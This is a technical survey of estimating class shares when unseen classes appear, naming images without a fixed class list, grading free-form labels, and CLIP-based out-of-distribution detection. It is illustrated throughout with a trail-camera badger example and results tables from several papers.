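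| Image type | Known class 1 | Known class 2 | All new images | Extra class, solution A | Extra class, solution B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.356 | 0.170 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.207 | 0.068 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.305 | 0.763 | 0.984 |

Solution A has shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, while solution B has 19%, 50% and 31%. Both reproduce the "all new images" column, and both satisfy weak positivity, A on types 3 and 4 and B on types 1 and 2. (For type 3 in solution B, the paper prints 0.0645, but the sums only work with 0.00645.)

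Garg and colleagues give two stronger conditions, either of which is sufficient. Under strong positivity, each known class produces some images that no other class produces, known or new. The share of class $j$ is then

$$q_j = \min_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x \mid j)},$$

where the minimum runs over images that class $j$ can produce. On images that only deer produce, the ratio equals the share of deer. Elsewhere other animals add to the numerator, so the ratio can only be larger. In effect, the formula gives deer the largest share that the data allow. The second condition, separability, requires that the extra class never produces an image that a known class could produce. The known shares then solve a linear system restricted to those images.

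Neither condition holds in the counterexample. Unlabelled images can't confirm either one, because the description with 60% "other" violates both and fits the images equally well.

### What happens when the assumption is slightly wrong

Suppose the reserve computes a score for every image and sets a threshold that half of the deer images and half of the fox images exceed. In the new month, 40% of all images exceed it. If no badger images exceed it, the known classes make up 0.40/0.50 = 80% of the images, and badgers make up the other 20%.

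Suppose that 10% of badgers also exceed the threshold. The region above it then holds 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% of the images. The same calculation gives 84% known classes, and the badger estimate drops to 16%. In general, if the region holds a fraction $a$ of each known class and $b$ of the new class, the estimate is the true share multiplied by $1 - b/a$. New-class images in the region therefore always lower the estimate, and a new class that scores exactly like the known ones would have an estimated share of zero.

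A higher threshold may exclude more badgers, but it leaves fewer images to count. With 1,000 new images, the 20% estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, if we treat the 50% as exact. If only 5% of deer and foxes exceeded the threshold, the margin would be about 24 points.

The example also relies on deer and foxes exceeding the threshold equally often. If 60% of deer and 40% of foxes exceeded it, half of the training images would still do so, because the training set is half deer and half foxes. But the new month has more than twice as many foxes as deer, so if no badgers exceeded the threshold, only 36.8% of its images would, and the estimate would be 26% badgers. An estimator therefore has to account for the shift among the known classes before it measures the extra one.

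Changes in appearance cause errors too. If snow lowered the fraction of deer and foxes above the threshold from 50% to 45%, a month with no badgers would appear to contain 10% badgers. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows more generally that the conditions that identify the shares under label shift are not enough once the known classes can change in other ways.

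### PULSE

Under strong positivity, one could solve a separate PU problem for each known class. If deer and foxes are the known classes and badgers are the new one, one would estimate the share of deer with foxes and badgers together as the negatives, do the same for foxes, and subtract both shares from 1 to get the share of badgers. Garg and colleagues found that this works poorly with many classes. PU methods tend to overestimate the positive class, and these errors add up when the shares are subtracted. With 100 known classes, overestimating each share by 0.3 percentage points lowers the estimate for the new class by 30 points.

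PULSE (Positive and Unlabeled learning post Label Shift Estimation) instead uses the separate estimates only for the relative proportions of the known classes, then solves one PU problem for the new class.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, holding some out.
2. For each known class, find a threshold on the classifier's probability above which nearly all images belong to that class. Divide the fraction of new images above the threshold by the fraction of held-out images of the class above it. Rescale the results to sum to one.
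3. Resample the labelled images to those proportions.
4. Train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell the resampled images from the new ones, and estimate the new class's share from its scores with the same threshold method.
5. Combine the two classifiers. The discriminator gives the probability that an image belongs to the new class, and the first classifier, corrected for label shift, divides the remaining probability among the known classes.

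Suppose that 40% of held-out deer exceed the deer threshold and 10.8% of the new images do. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimate of 27% deer. If the same calculation gives 63% foxes, only 10% is left for badgers. Both estimates are too high by an eighth, but their ratio of 30 to 70 is correct, and PULSE keeps only the ratio. This rescaling wouldn't help if the method overestimated deer but not foxes. Garg and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that they hope to replace.

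In step 4, a large network could learn to separate the two sets by memorising individual pictures, because most of the new images are also deer and foxes. PULSE therefore alternates between estimating the new class's share and training the discriminator. If the current estimate is 20%, it drops the 80% of new images that the discriminator scores as least likely to be new, since these are probably the deer and foxes.

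Garg and colleagues tested on seven datasets of images, text, gene-expression data and medical pictures. For each, they picked some classes at random as new and merged them into one, which made up 22% to 64% of the new data. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. Share error is the absolute error in the new class's estimated share, in percentage points.

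| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 share error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 share error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 67.1% | – | 46.6% | – |
| Discriminator without label-shift correction | 47.4% | 33.1 | 45.8% | 4.6 |
| One PU problem per class | 83.6% | 3.6 | 36.3% | 29.8 |
| PULSE | 86.1% | 0.8 | 63.4% | 7.8 |

Solving separate PU problems worked well with few classes and badly with many, consistent with the accumulation argument. On CIFAR-100, the combined classifier also rejected far too many known-class images. It recognised 99.1% of new-class images but only 22.6% of known-class images, while PULSE recognised 63.5% and 67.2%, respectively. The paper reports that PULSE was best on every dataset for both tasks, but on CIFAR-100 the uncorrected discriminator estimated the new class's share more accurately. On the other five datasets, PULSE had the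 smallest error of the methods compared, between 4.3 and 6.1 percentage points. If the true share of badgers in a reserve were 20%, an error of 5 points would be a quarter of that share.

In these experiments, Garg and colleagues split each dataset at random, so old and new deer photographs come from the same source and the label-shift assumption holds by construction. They left cases where appearance also changes to future work. They also warn that the method can fail if the classifier has no score threshold above which nearly all images belong to one class. When such thresholds exist, the error bound for the first stage shrinks as the samples grow, but the number of labelled images it requires rises roughly with the cube of the number of classes.

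### Starting from an out-of-distribution detector

Many developers already have an OOD detector and would rather not train a discriminator for each new batch. *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) estimates the shares from two existing models without retraining either one. The first is a classifier that gives probabilities $f_j(x)$ over the known classes, and the second is a detector $h(x)$ that gives the probability that an image belongs to any of those classes.

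The first stage supplies something that the detector lacks, a training share for the extra class. The method imagines a training mixture in which a fraction $\rho$ of images belong to known classes, and assumes that the detector's probabilities are accurate for it. The detector's average output must then equal $\rho$. Let $\mu_1$ be its average on known-class images and $\mu_0$ its average on a reference set of OOD images, so that

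$$\rho = \rho\,\mu_1 + (1-\rho)\,\mu_0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \rho = \frac{\mu_0}{1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0}.$$

If the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, then $\rho$ is 0.5.

In the second stage, each image gets $k+1$ probabilities: $h(x) f_j(x)$ for each known class and $1 - h(x)$ for the extra one. The matching training shares are $\rho\, p_j$ and $1 - \rho$. The EM algorithm for label shift then runs as before, with one more class.

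The third stage drops the assumption that the detector's probabilities are accurate. Let $\bar{h}$ be the detector's average output on the new images. The corrected estimate of the known classes' combined share is

$$\frac{\bar{h} - \mu_0}{\mu_1 - \mu_0},$$

which is the confusion-matrix correction with two classes, known and OOD. In the badger month, if badgers score like the reference images, $\bar{h}$ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the formula returns 80% known classes. The correction assumes either that every known class has the same average score or that the known classes have kept their relative proportions.

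It also assumes that real OOD images score like the reference images, which seems to me the more doubtful assumption. Ye and colleagues make the reference set by blending random noise into the training images, so they need no real OOD images. But a noisy picture of a fox is a poor substitute for a picture of a badger. If badgers look enough like foxes that the detector scores them 0.6 on average, $\bar{h}$ rises to 0.84 and the estimated badger share falls from 20% to 7.5%. PULSE would be less prone to this error because it learns about the new class from the new images.

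Ye and colleagues tested the method with five existing detectors on networks trained from scratch. In one set of CIFAR-100 tests, the known classes' shares decreased gradually from one class to the next, with the largest share ten times the smallest. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratios $q_j/p_j$ for the known classes. "Near" OOD images are other everyday photographs, and "far" ones include handwritten digits and textures.

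| Estimate | As many OOD as known images, near | Same, far | One OOD per ten known, near | Same, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training proportions, unchanged | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Black-box shift estimation | 0.53 | 4.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| EM without an extra class | 0.87 | 9.66 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Three-stage method, OpenMax detector | 0.39 | 2.22 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

With one OOD image per ten known ones, the method clearly improved on the closed-list estimators. With equal numbers and far OOD images, it still did better than them, but keeping the training proportions would have been better than using any of the five detectors. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, however, four of the five detectors gave errors between 0.10 and 0.16 in the corresponding test, compared with 0.44 for keeping the training proportions.

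These errors concern only the known classes. Ye and colleagues plot estimates of the combined known share against the true values, and the third stage generally brings the two closer. Correcting the classifier with the estimated shares had little effect on its accuracy. The largest change was 1.7 points, on CIFAR-100 with the OpenMax detector.

### Allowing the new class to overlap with the known ones

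Badgers at dusk may look like foxes at dusk, so a region free of badgers may not exist. Liu and colleagues replace that requirement with an assumption about how the classes differ. They pick one known class as a baseline, with density $f_0(x)$, and assume that every other class, including the new one, has the density

$$f_j(x) = f_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(\alpha_j + \beta_j^{\top} \phi(x)\right),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features chosen in advance and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are parameters to estimate. The baseline can have any shape, which is why the method is called semiparametric. Two bell curves with the same width but different centres satisfy the assumption with $\phi(x) = x$, even though they overlap everywhere.

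This rules out moving half of the deer and foxes into the extra class. A mixture of several bell curves is not a bell curve of the same width, so it does not have the required form. Liu and colleagues prove that the shares are identifiable if the new class is present, all classes differ in their $\beta_j$, and no feature is redundant.

Their algorithm is another version of EM. In each round, it estimates each new image's probability of belonging to each class, fits a logistic regression to the labelled images and the new ones weighted by those probabilities, and averages the probabilities to update the shares. The EM algorithm for ordinary label shift does not refit the classifier. The new algorithm may stop at a local optimum, so the paper recommends several starting points. The method also gives a confidence interval for a share, which contains every value for which the best achievable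 fit is not significantly worse than the overall best. The paper describes these as the first statistically valid intervals for open-set label shift.

In a simulation with three known classes and a new class making up 40% of the test data, this method estimated the new class's share with a root-mean-square error of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for PULSE. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true shares in 93% to 95% of runs. The comparison favours this method because the simulated data came from overlapping bell curves, which satisfy its assumption and violate the one behind PULSE.

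A test on real data used 2,000 mobile phones described by 20 features such as memory and weight, with the most expensive quarter as the new class.

| Price class | True share | Semiparametric estimate (95% interval) | PULSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% (18.5–23.0) | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% (16.6–21.0) | 13.3% |
| Third | 20% | 19.1% (17.0–21.4) | 36.8% |
| Highest (new) | 40% | 41.4% (38.7–44.2) | 38.8% |

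PULSE estimated the new class's share slightly more accurately but confused the known classes, and its classification accuracy was 78.9%, against 94.5% for the semiparametric method. The comparison used one small table of phone specifications, so it is weak evidence about photographs.

### Where a vision-language model would fit

All three methods could use CLIP. Its image embeddings could be the features $\phi(x)$ in the semiparametric model, or the input to the discriminator in PULSE. A score that compares an image with the known class names could be the detector $h(x)$ in the three-stage method. If CLIP's embeddings separate badgers from foxes better than a network trained only on deer and foxes does, a smaller share of the images above a suitable threshold would show badgers, and the estimates should improve.

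None of the three papers tested vision-language models. Garg and colleagues used conventional image networks, and in one experiment pre-trained them on the labelled and unlabelled images without text. This improved every method, and PULSE still performed best. Ye and colleagues used detectors that take the outputs and internal features of an image classifier. Liu and colleagues suggest using the embedding layer of a pre-trained network as $\phi(x)$ for images, but they ran no experiments on images.

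Both methods would need some adaptation. The three-stage method would have to convert text-based scores, which are not probabilities, using a logistic regression or a threshold, as Ye and colleagues do for their detectors. CLIP's unknown class prior would also distort the method's EM step. Training a small classifier on CLIP embeddings with the reserve's own labels would avoid that problem. The semiparametric model needs a coefficient for every feature of every class, so CLIP embeddings would require hundreds of coefficients per class. Liu and colleagues leave high-dimensional features to future work.

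### One extra class for everything unlisted

Suppose the next month has 10% badgers and 10% cars. If its assumptions hold, PULSE estimates 20% for class $k+1$, the same as in the month with 20% badgers. If cars then replaced all the badgers, the estimate would still be 20%.

Pooling badgers with cars can also make the total wrong. In the three-stage example, the detector's average score was 0.6 on badgers and 0.1 on the reference images. If cars also average 0.1, the method estimates 7.5% for a month with 20% badgers, 13.8% for one with 10% of each, and 20% for one with 20% cars. The estimate could therefore rise because cars are replacing badgers, even if the total hasn't changed. In the semiparametric model, a blend of badgers and cars generally doesn't fit the assumed form even if each class does, for the same reason that the model could exclude a blend of deer, foxes and badgers.

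PULSE and the semiparametric method also give each image a probability of belonging to the extra class, so the reserve could sort its photographs by that probability and check the highest-ranked ones. These would include both badgers and cars, mixed together and unlabelled. To separate them into named classes, the reserve would need candidate names, which a vision-language model can generate from the images.

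## Naming what is in an image without a class list

Researchers first took names for unlisted classes from the captions of other images, and later from a dictionary of nouns. Most recent methods use a generative vision-language model to produce the names.

### Captions and dictionaries

Conti, Fini and colleagues introduced the problem in *Vocabulary-free Image Classification* (2023), along with a method called CaSED. CaSED takes one image and a large collection of captions, and outputs one name.

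1. CLIP embeds the image, and the method retrieves the captions with the most similar text embeddings.
2. A text-processing step extracts nouns from those captions as candidate names.
3. CLIP scores each candidate against the image and against the retrieved captions, and the candidate with the highest combined score becomes the answer.

For the badger photograph, the retrieved captions might include "a badger crossing a lawn at night" and "a skunk by a fence". The candidates would be "badger", "lawn", "night", "skunk" and "fence", and CLIP should score "badger" highest. If none of the captions mentioned a badger, the method could not output "badger".

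NOVIC, from *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (Allgeuer, Ahrens and Wermter, 2024), does not use the caption search. A small network called an object decoder turns the CLIP embedding of an image into a noun, one token at a time. The decoder trains on text alone. Allgeuer and colleagues collected 42,919 nouns, put them into captions such as "a blurry photo of a bottle", and had GPT-3.5 write another 1.8 million captions. CLIP's text encoder embedded each caption, and the decoder learned to recover the noun. When classifying an image, the decoder receives an embedding from CLIP's image encoder instead.

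That swap is difficult because CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the embedding space. An image and its matching caption are typically 70° to 85° apart, only 8° to 12° closer than an unrelated pair. Allgeuer and colleagues therefore added random noise to the text embeddings during training, so that the decoder could not rely on their exact positions. On a varied set of 272 photographs, the system scored 19.4% with noise about as long as the embedding and 77.6% with noise 3.25 times as long.

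The best version, built on a stronger CLIP-type model, reached 87.5% on the same photographs. A larger dictionary did not always help. Going from 11,897 nouns to all 42,919 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.1% to 60.6%, even though the decoder could only output ImageNet class names in that test. The decoder also inherited some of CLIP's sensitivity to written words, and labelled a sign reading "Aral" as "ara", a kind of macaw.

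### Asking an open question

A generative model needs only the image and a question such as "What is the main object in the image?", and the prompt can also set the level of detail. Kisel and colleagues asked for the most specific label the picture supported and told the model to name only the dominant object. With that prompt, a model might answer "fallen log" for a photo in which a badger appears small and half hidden behind a log.

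In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) tested 13 generative models on ten datasets. The models outperformed both the earlier CaSED method and a simpler CLIP retrieval method, but did worse than CLIP with the full list of class names. That list gives CLIP a large advantage, because the correct name is always among its options. Conti and colleagues also found that tailored prompts and step-by-step reasoning can reduce the generative models' errors.

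Adding unlabeled example images to the prompt can also help a model name what is in an image. CIRCLE, the method introduced in *Large Multimodal Models as General In Context Classifiers* (Garosi, 2026), gives the examples provisional names and repeatedly revises each name using the other examples. It outperformed contrastive models at naming images without a class list.

### Grading free-form names

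Suppose the reference label is "badger" and a model gives one of four answers. The table shows how each answer is graded under four methods (the similarity scores are invented).

| Answer | Exact match | Inclusion | Text similarity | Language model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "badger" | Right | Right | 1.00 | Specific |
| "European badger" | Wrong | Right | 0.85 | More specific |
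| "mammal" | Wrong | Wrong | 0.55 | Generic |
| "raccoon" | Wrong | Wrong | 0.65 | Wrong |

Exact match treats the last three answers alike, although two of them may be true. Inclusion checks whether the label appears anywhere in the answer. For the label "badger", it accepts "European badger", but it also accepts "a badger or a raccoon". It would reject the answer "badger" if the label were "European badger".

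Inclusion also depends heavily on how a dataset words its labels. *Fine-R1* (2026) used inclusion to score general-purpose models on six datasets, each with its classes split into two groups. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision scored 46.5% on one group of flowers and 0.1% on the other. Six other models also scored below 2.5% on the second group. It is unlikely that all these models failed to recognise nearly every flower in that group, so its labels may be names that they rarely write.

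Text similarity compares the embeddings of the answer and the label. It gives partial credit for relatedness rather than correctness, so a related but wrong answer such as "raccoon" can score above a correct but general one such as "mammal". When similarity is used to map answers to class names, the result also depends on the text encoder. Kisel and colleagues scored the same Qwen3-VL answers with different encoders and ways of phrasing the class names, and accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%.

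A language model can judge the relation between the two names more directly. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) uses one to sort answers into six categories, from least to most informative: wrong, abstention, generic, less specific, specific and more specific. "Less specific" means a close parent category, such as "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler. Two large judge models agreed on 90% to 92% of answers, while a smaller model agreed with the main judge on only 69% to 75%. The judge sees the two names but not the image, so it would probably also classify "American badger" as more specific than "badger" when the photograph shows a European one.

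The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Angheben and colleagues also graded models with the measures Conti and colleagues had used. The table shows averages for two datasets, one of car models and one of aircraft models.

| Method | Inclusion | Accepted by a language model | Text similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaSED | 0.7 | 47.1 | 38.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.4 | 70.4 | 45.8 |

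LLaVA-OneVision never produced a full label, yet the language model accepted more of its answers than any other system's. Its answers were probably mostly "car" or "aircraft", which are true but uninformative.

Allgeuer and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared NOVIC with the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), an image tagger. On 1,000 Wikipedia pictures, RAM scored 80.7% and a standard version of NOVIC scored 72.5%. When the researchers halved the credit for coarse labels, RAM's score fell to 60.0% and NOVIC's to 71.9%. On a set of dog-breed photographs, RAM answered "dog" 88% of the time and never named a breed.

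Angheben and colleagues deal with this by reporting two numbers. Correctness is the share of answers that are not wrong. Specificity is the average score of those answers, with 0.25 for an abstention, 0.5 for a generic answer, 0.75 for an answer less specific than the label, and 1 for one at least as specific. In the badger example, three of the four answers are not wrong, so correctness is 0.75, and specificity is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. The overall score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.79.

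Under this scheme, a system that answered "mammal" for every badger would score 1 for correctness and 0.5 for specificity, or 0.67 overall. Always answering "car" or "aircraft" on the car and aircraft datasets would also score 0.67. CaSED and three of the four generative models tested without special prompts or extra training did worse on those datasets, scoring between 0.57 and 0.63. The fourth, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scored 0.69.

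### Errors in the reference labels

Even a good grading rule gives the wrong result if the reference label is wrong. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes, allowing several labels per image. The original label was wrong for 13.8% of the images, including 4.3% that showed nothing from any ImageNet class. Another 34.4% kept the original label but gained at least one more.

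The table compares open questions with closed ones, in which the prompt listed all 1,000 classes. Both sets of scores use the mapping to the nearest class name.

| Model | Open, original labels | Open, corrected | Closed, original | Closed, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 62.0% | 70.6% | 52.7% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 68.2% | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 74.4% |
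| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 82.4% |

Open questions worked better for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL, and closed ones for InternVL3.5 and GPT-4o. Correcting the labels did not change this. An earlier study found open questions consistently worse, which Kisel and colleagues attribute to its use of inclusion to match answers to classes. They left out GPT-5 because of problems with its API.

The corrected labels raised the scores in the table by 6.0 to 10.2 points. The largest gain overall was 10.8 points, for PaliGemma 2, a weaker model that scored 37.1% on the original labels and could be tested only on the open question. Contrastive models gained 3.0 to 4.1 points. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, lost 0.1 points. With the corrected labels, EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

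Part of each gain came from more lenient scoring. Kisel and colleagues accepted any of an image's corrected labels, and counted every answer as correct for the 4.3% of images with no valid class. EVA-02 was scored the same way and did not gain, so lenient scoring can't fully explain the generative models' gains. On images with a single correct label that differed from the original, EVA-02 scored 26.8%, against 39.0% for InternVL3.5. EVA-02 probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, from training on the dataset.

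Most wild animals were too difficult for the annotators, so an expert relabelled four classes from the weasel family, which also includes badgers. Only 70% of the 159 images had a correct original label. ImageNet's "polecat" class, for example, mixes several species, and only about a third of its images show the European polecat. GPT-4o's accuracy with a list of classes was 64% on the original labels and 84% on the corrected ones. But it recognised only 5 of the 28 polecats, while the largest SigLIP 2 model recognised 22. A badger look-alike could therefore receive a plausible but wrong name, and non-expert annotators might not notice.

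Generative models can also help find labelling errors. In a second round, annotators looked at GPT-4o's answer for images where their new label differed from both that answer and the original label. In about half of these cases, they replaced their label with GPT-4o's or added it. The annotators did not know which suggestion came from the model, but seeing it may have influenced them.

A closed question with a short list of names can make a model look much more accurate. On a sample of 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose between the correct name and three random ones. The score fell to 90.7% when the three alternatives were classes that EVA-02 often confused with the correct one, and to 74.7% with the full list. GPT-4o also did better when all ten images in a request came from the same class. Its accuracy on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%,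 because it tended to repeat one answer. Trail cameras often take several pictures of the same animal, so sending them together could improve accuracy or spread one mistake across the whole series.

### Hallucinated names

Models sometimes answer with a name outside the list even when the prompt tells them to stay within it. Kisel and colleagues call these answers "out-of-prompt" and note that researchers often call them hallucinations. The table shows how common they were and how often mapping them to the nearest class name gave a correct label.

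| Model | All images | Images with no valid class | Out-of-list answers mapped correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 24.2% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 26.8% | 42.5% | 44.5% |

"Hallucination" is a misleading word for many of these answers. About 35% of GPT-4o's were parts of a listed name, and another 6% were refusals to answer. The paper labels the rest, over half, "wrong", meaning only that the name matched nothing on the list. One of its examples is "seagull", which isn't an ImageNet class. If the reserve's prompt listed only deer and foxes, "badger" would count as a hallucination even when it was correct. A model can also name an animal that isn't in the picture, and comparing its answer with the list doesn't distinguish this error from a correct name that the list lacks.

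Three of the models gave out-of-list names two to three times as often for images with no valid class as for images with one, and LLaVA-OneVision did so 1.6 times as often. An out-of-list name alone is still weak evidence that an image is OOD, because most images had a valid class. Only 220 of GPT-4o's 1,647 out-of-list answers came from images without one.

### Specific or correct

A model that is unsure whether an animal is a badger can answer "badger" and risk being wrong, or give the safer answer "mammal". Angheben and colleagues tried to make a model's answers more specific without increasing its mistakes. They started from Qwen2.5-VL 7B and first had it answer each question 64 times. On photographs of flowers, food and pets, 40% of its single answers were at least as specific as the label, but for 74% of the images, at least one of the 64 answers was that specific.

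They took this as evidence that the model has the detailed knowledge but usually gives a more general answer. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judge used the true label to pick the best answer. A model choosing at random between a few similar dog breeds would also name the right one in most sets of 64 attempts.

Their method, SpeciaRL, uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. It works as follows for each training image.

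1. The model writes ten answers.
2. A language model sorts them into the six categories by comparing them with the true label.
3. The best category among the ten becomes the standard for that image. If it is "more specific", the standard drops to "specific".
4. Every answer that meets the standard gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Wrong answers never get a reward.
5. The training algorithm, called GRPO, raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for the same image and lowers that of the others.

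Suppose the label is "European badger" and the model's ten answers are six "mammal", three "badger" and one "raccoon". Only the "badger" answers get a reward. If the model had instead written nine "mammal" and one "raccoon", the "mammal" answers would get the reward. A simpler rule that rewards only the full label or something more specific would give every answer 0 in both cases, so the model would lose nothing by guessing a wrong species instead of answering "mammal".

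Training used 3,000 labelled photographs of birds. The tests used other subjects to check whether the model would give specific answers for those too.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Flowers, food, pets: specificity | Correctness | Cars, aircraft: specificity | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.919 |
| Prompted to "be specific" | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.652 | 0.890 |
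| Trained on written examples | 0.935 | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| Simpler reward | 0.875 | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.833 |
| SpeciaRL | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.855 |

Averaged across flowers, food and pets, SpeciaRL made answers much more specific with almost no loss of correctness, although wrong answers on food rose from 13.2% to 18.9%. Wrong answers rose more on aircraft, from 6.7% to 20.9%, while the share of answers matching the exact label rose from 6.6% to 46.5%.

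The moving standard accounts for only a small part of the improvement. A fixed reward of 1 for a specific answer, 0.75 for a less specific one and 0.5 for a generic one gave an overall score of 0.878 on flowers, food and pets, compared with 0.883 for SpeciaRL. The fixed reward gave higher correctness, at 0.874. Most of the improvement over the simpler reward seems to come from giving some credit for true but general answers.

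Changing the prompt can shift the balance between specificity and correctness without training. With instructions to abstain if unsure and otherwise give the most specific label the evidence supported, the unmodified model's specificity rose to 0.814 and its correctness stayed at 0.849. With instructions to always give the finest label and never abstain, its specificity reached 0.884 but its correctness fell to 0.764.

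The harmonic mean gives specificity and correctness equal weight, but the best balance depends on how the reserve will use the names. "Mammal" is too general to be a useful candidate name, because it fits deer and foxes as well as badgers. A wrong species name could do more harm if it went straight into the reserve's records than if it were one of several candidates that a person or another model then checked against the image.

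## Scoring an image against generated class names

A generated name such as "badger" can help detect a new class as well as label it. CLIP compares the image with the generated name and the known names. If the generated name fits much better, the image probably belongs to no known class. Detectors of this kind differ mainly in where the extra names come from. Their shared weakness is that an extra name may also fit images of a known class.

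### Scoring with the known names alone

Ming and colleagues use the largest softmax probability as a detection score, called maximum concept matching (MCM), which needs no extra class names. Suppose a badger photograph has a similarity of 0.22 to "deer" and 0.24 to "fox" (the similarities in this section are invented). At a temperature of 0.01, "fox" gets a probability of 0.88. A photograph of a fox in fog, with similarities of 0.23 to "deer" and 0.25 to "fox", also gets 0.88, so no MCM threshold can accept the fox and reject the badger.

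Changing the temperature doesn't help when there are only two known names, because the images keep the same order at any temperature.

With many names, the temperature matters. A husky may match "husky" and "malamute" equally well. At 0.01, each name gets about half of the probability, and a clear picture of a known class looks doubtful. At 1, the temperature MCM uses, all $k$ known names contribute almost equally to the denominator of the softmax, and the score is approximately

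$$\max_{c} P(c \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\, \exp\!\left(s_{\max}(x) - \bar{s}(x)\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity of the best match and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all known names. MCM then measures how far the best match stands above the average, and one close competitor hardly changes the result.

Ming and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about OOD images, the softmax accepts no more of them than the maximum cosine similarity does if the temperature exceeds a certain bound. For a test with 100 ImageNet classes, they estimate the bound at 0.65, below their default temperature of 1. This estimate is fragile because they read the detection threshold off a plot as about 0.011, and the bound's denominator is 1 less than 100 times that threshold. If the threshold were 0.0105, the bound would be 1.25 and the proof would not cover the default. The experimental evidence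 is firmer: the softmax lowered the average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7% with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known list.

MCM does much better when the list of known classes is narrow. With car models as the known classes and the same four OOD collections, its FPR95 was below 0.1%. Those collections show plants, scenes and textures, so this result gives little evidence of how well MCM would detect a car model that isn't on the list.

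### Adding a candidate name

Now add the candidate name "badger", to which the badger photograph has a similarity of 0.28. Instead of taking the largest probability, the detector adds up the probabilities of all the known names. If $G$ is the set of candidate names, this known share is

$$r(x) = \frac{\sum_{c \in K} \exp\left(s_c(x)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{c \in K} \exp\left(s_c(x)/\tau\right) + \sum_{g \in G} \exp\left(s_g(x)/\tau\right)}.$$

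For the badger photograph, the exponents are 22 for "deer", 24 for "fox" and 28 for "badger", and the known share is 0.02. If the foggy fox image has a similarity of 0.20 to "badger", its known share is 0.99, so almost any threshold now separates the two images.

The detector can reject an image of a new class even if the candidate name is wrong. If the list contained "raccoon" instead of "badger", and the photograph's similarity to "raccoon" were 0.26, the known share would be 0.13. The detector would still reject the badger, but anyone who used "raccoon" as a label would record the wrong species.

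This score needs a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the known share would be 0.66 for the badger and 0.68 for the foggy fox. With thousands of candidate names, small differences in similarity to the irrelevant ones could easily outweigh the effect of the one that fits.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, tested the known share with the true names of the OOD classes as the candidates, an idea from *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The known list was the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the OOD images were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-ups from Textures. FPR95 averaged 14.7% at a temperature of 0.01 and 64.2% at a temperature of 1. A deployed detector would not have the true names, so the 14.7% is best read as a rough target for methods that have to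 guess them.

### Names generated from the test image

*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces ZOC, a method that generates new candidate class names for every image. ZOC adds a text decoder to CLIP, trained on captioned photographs from the COCO dataset.

1. The decoder writes a caption from CLIP's embedding of the image, one word at a time.
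2. At each position in the caption, the method keeps the 35 most probable words, and all of these words become candidate names.
3. CLIP scores the image against the known names and the candidates. The OOD score is one minus the known share.

Keeping 35 words per position gives more variety than a single caption would. In one example from the paper, the candidates for an image of a boat do not include "boat", but related words still receive enough probability for ZOC to flag the image.

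The experiments used five benchmarks of small photographs. In most of them, the known and OOD classes came from the same dataset, so the OOD images were other everyday objects and animals. ZOC had an average AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.873 for CLIP's largest softmax probability and 0.899 for a version of CLIP fine-tuned on labelled images of the known classes. On CIFAR-100, with 20 known classes and 80 OOD ones, the fine-tuned model was slightly better than ZOC.

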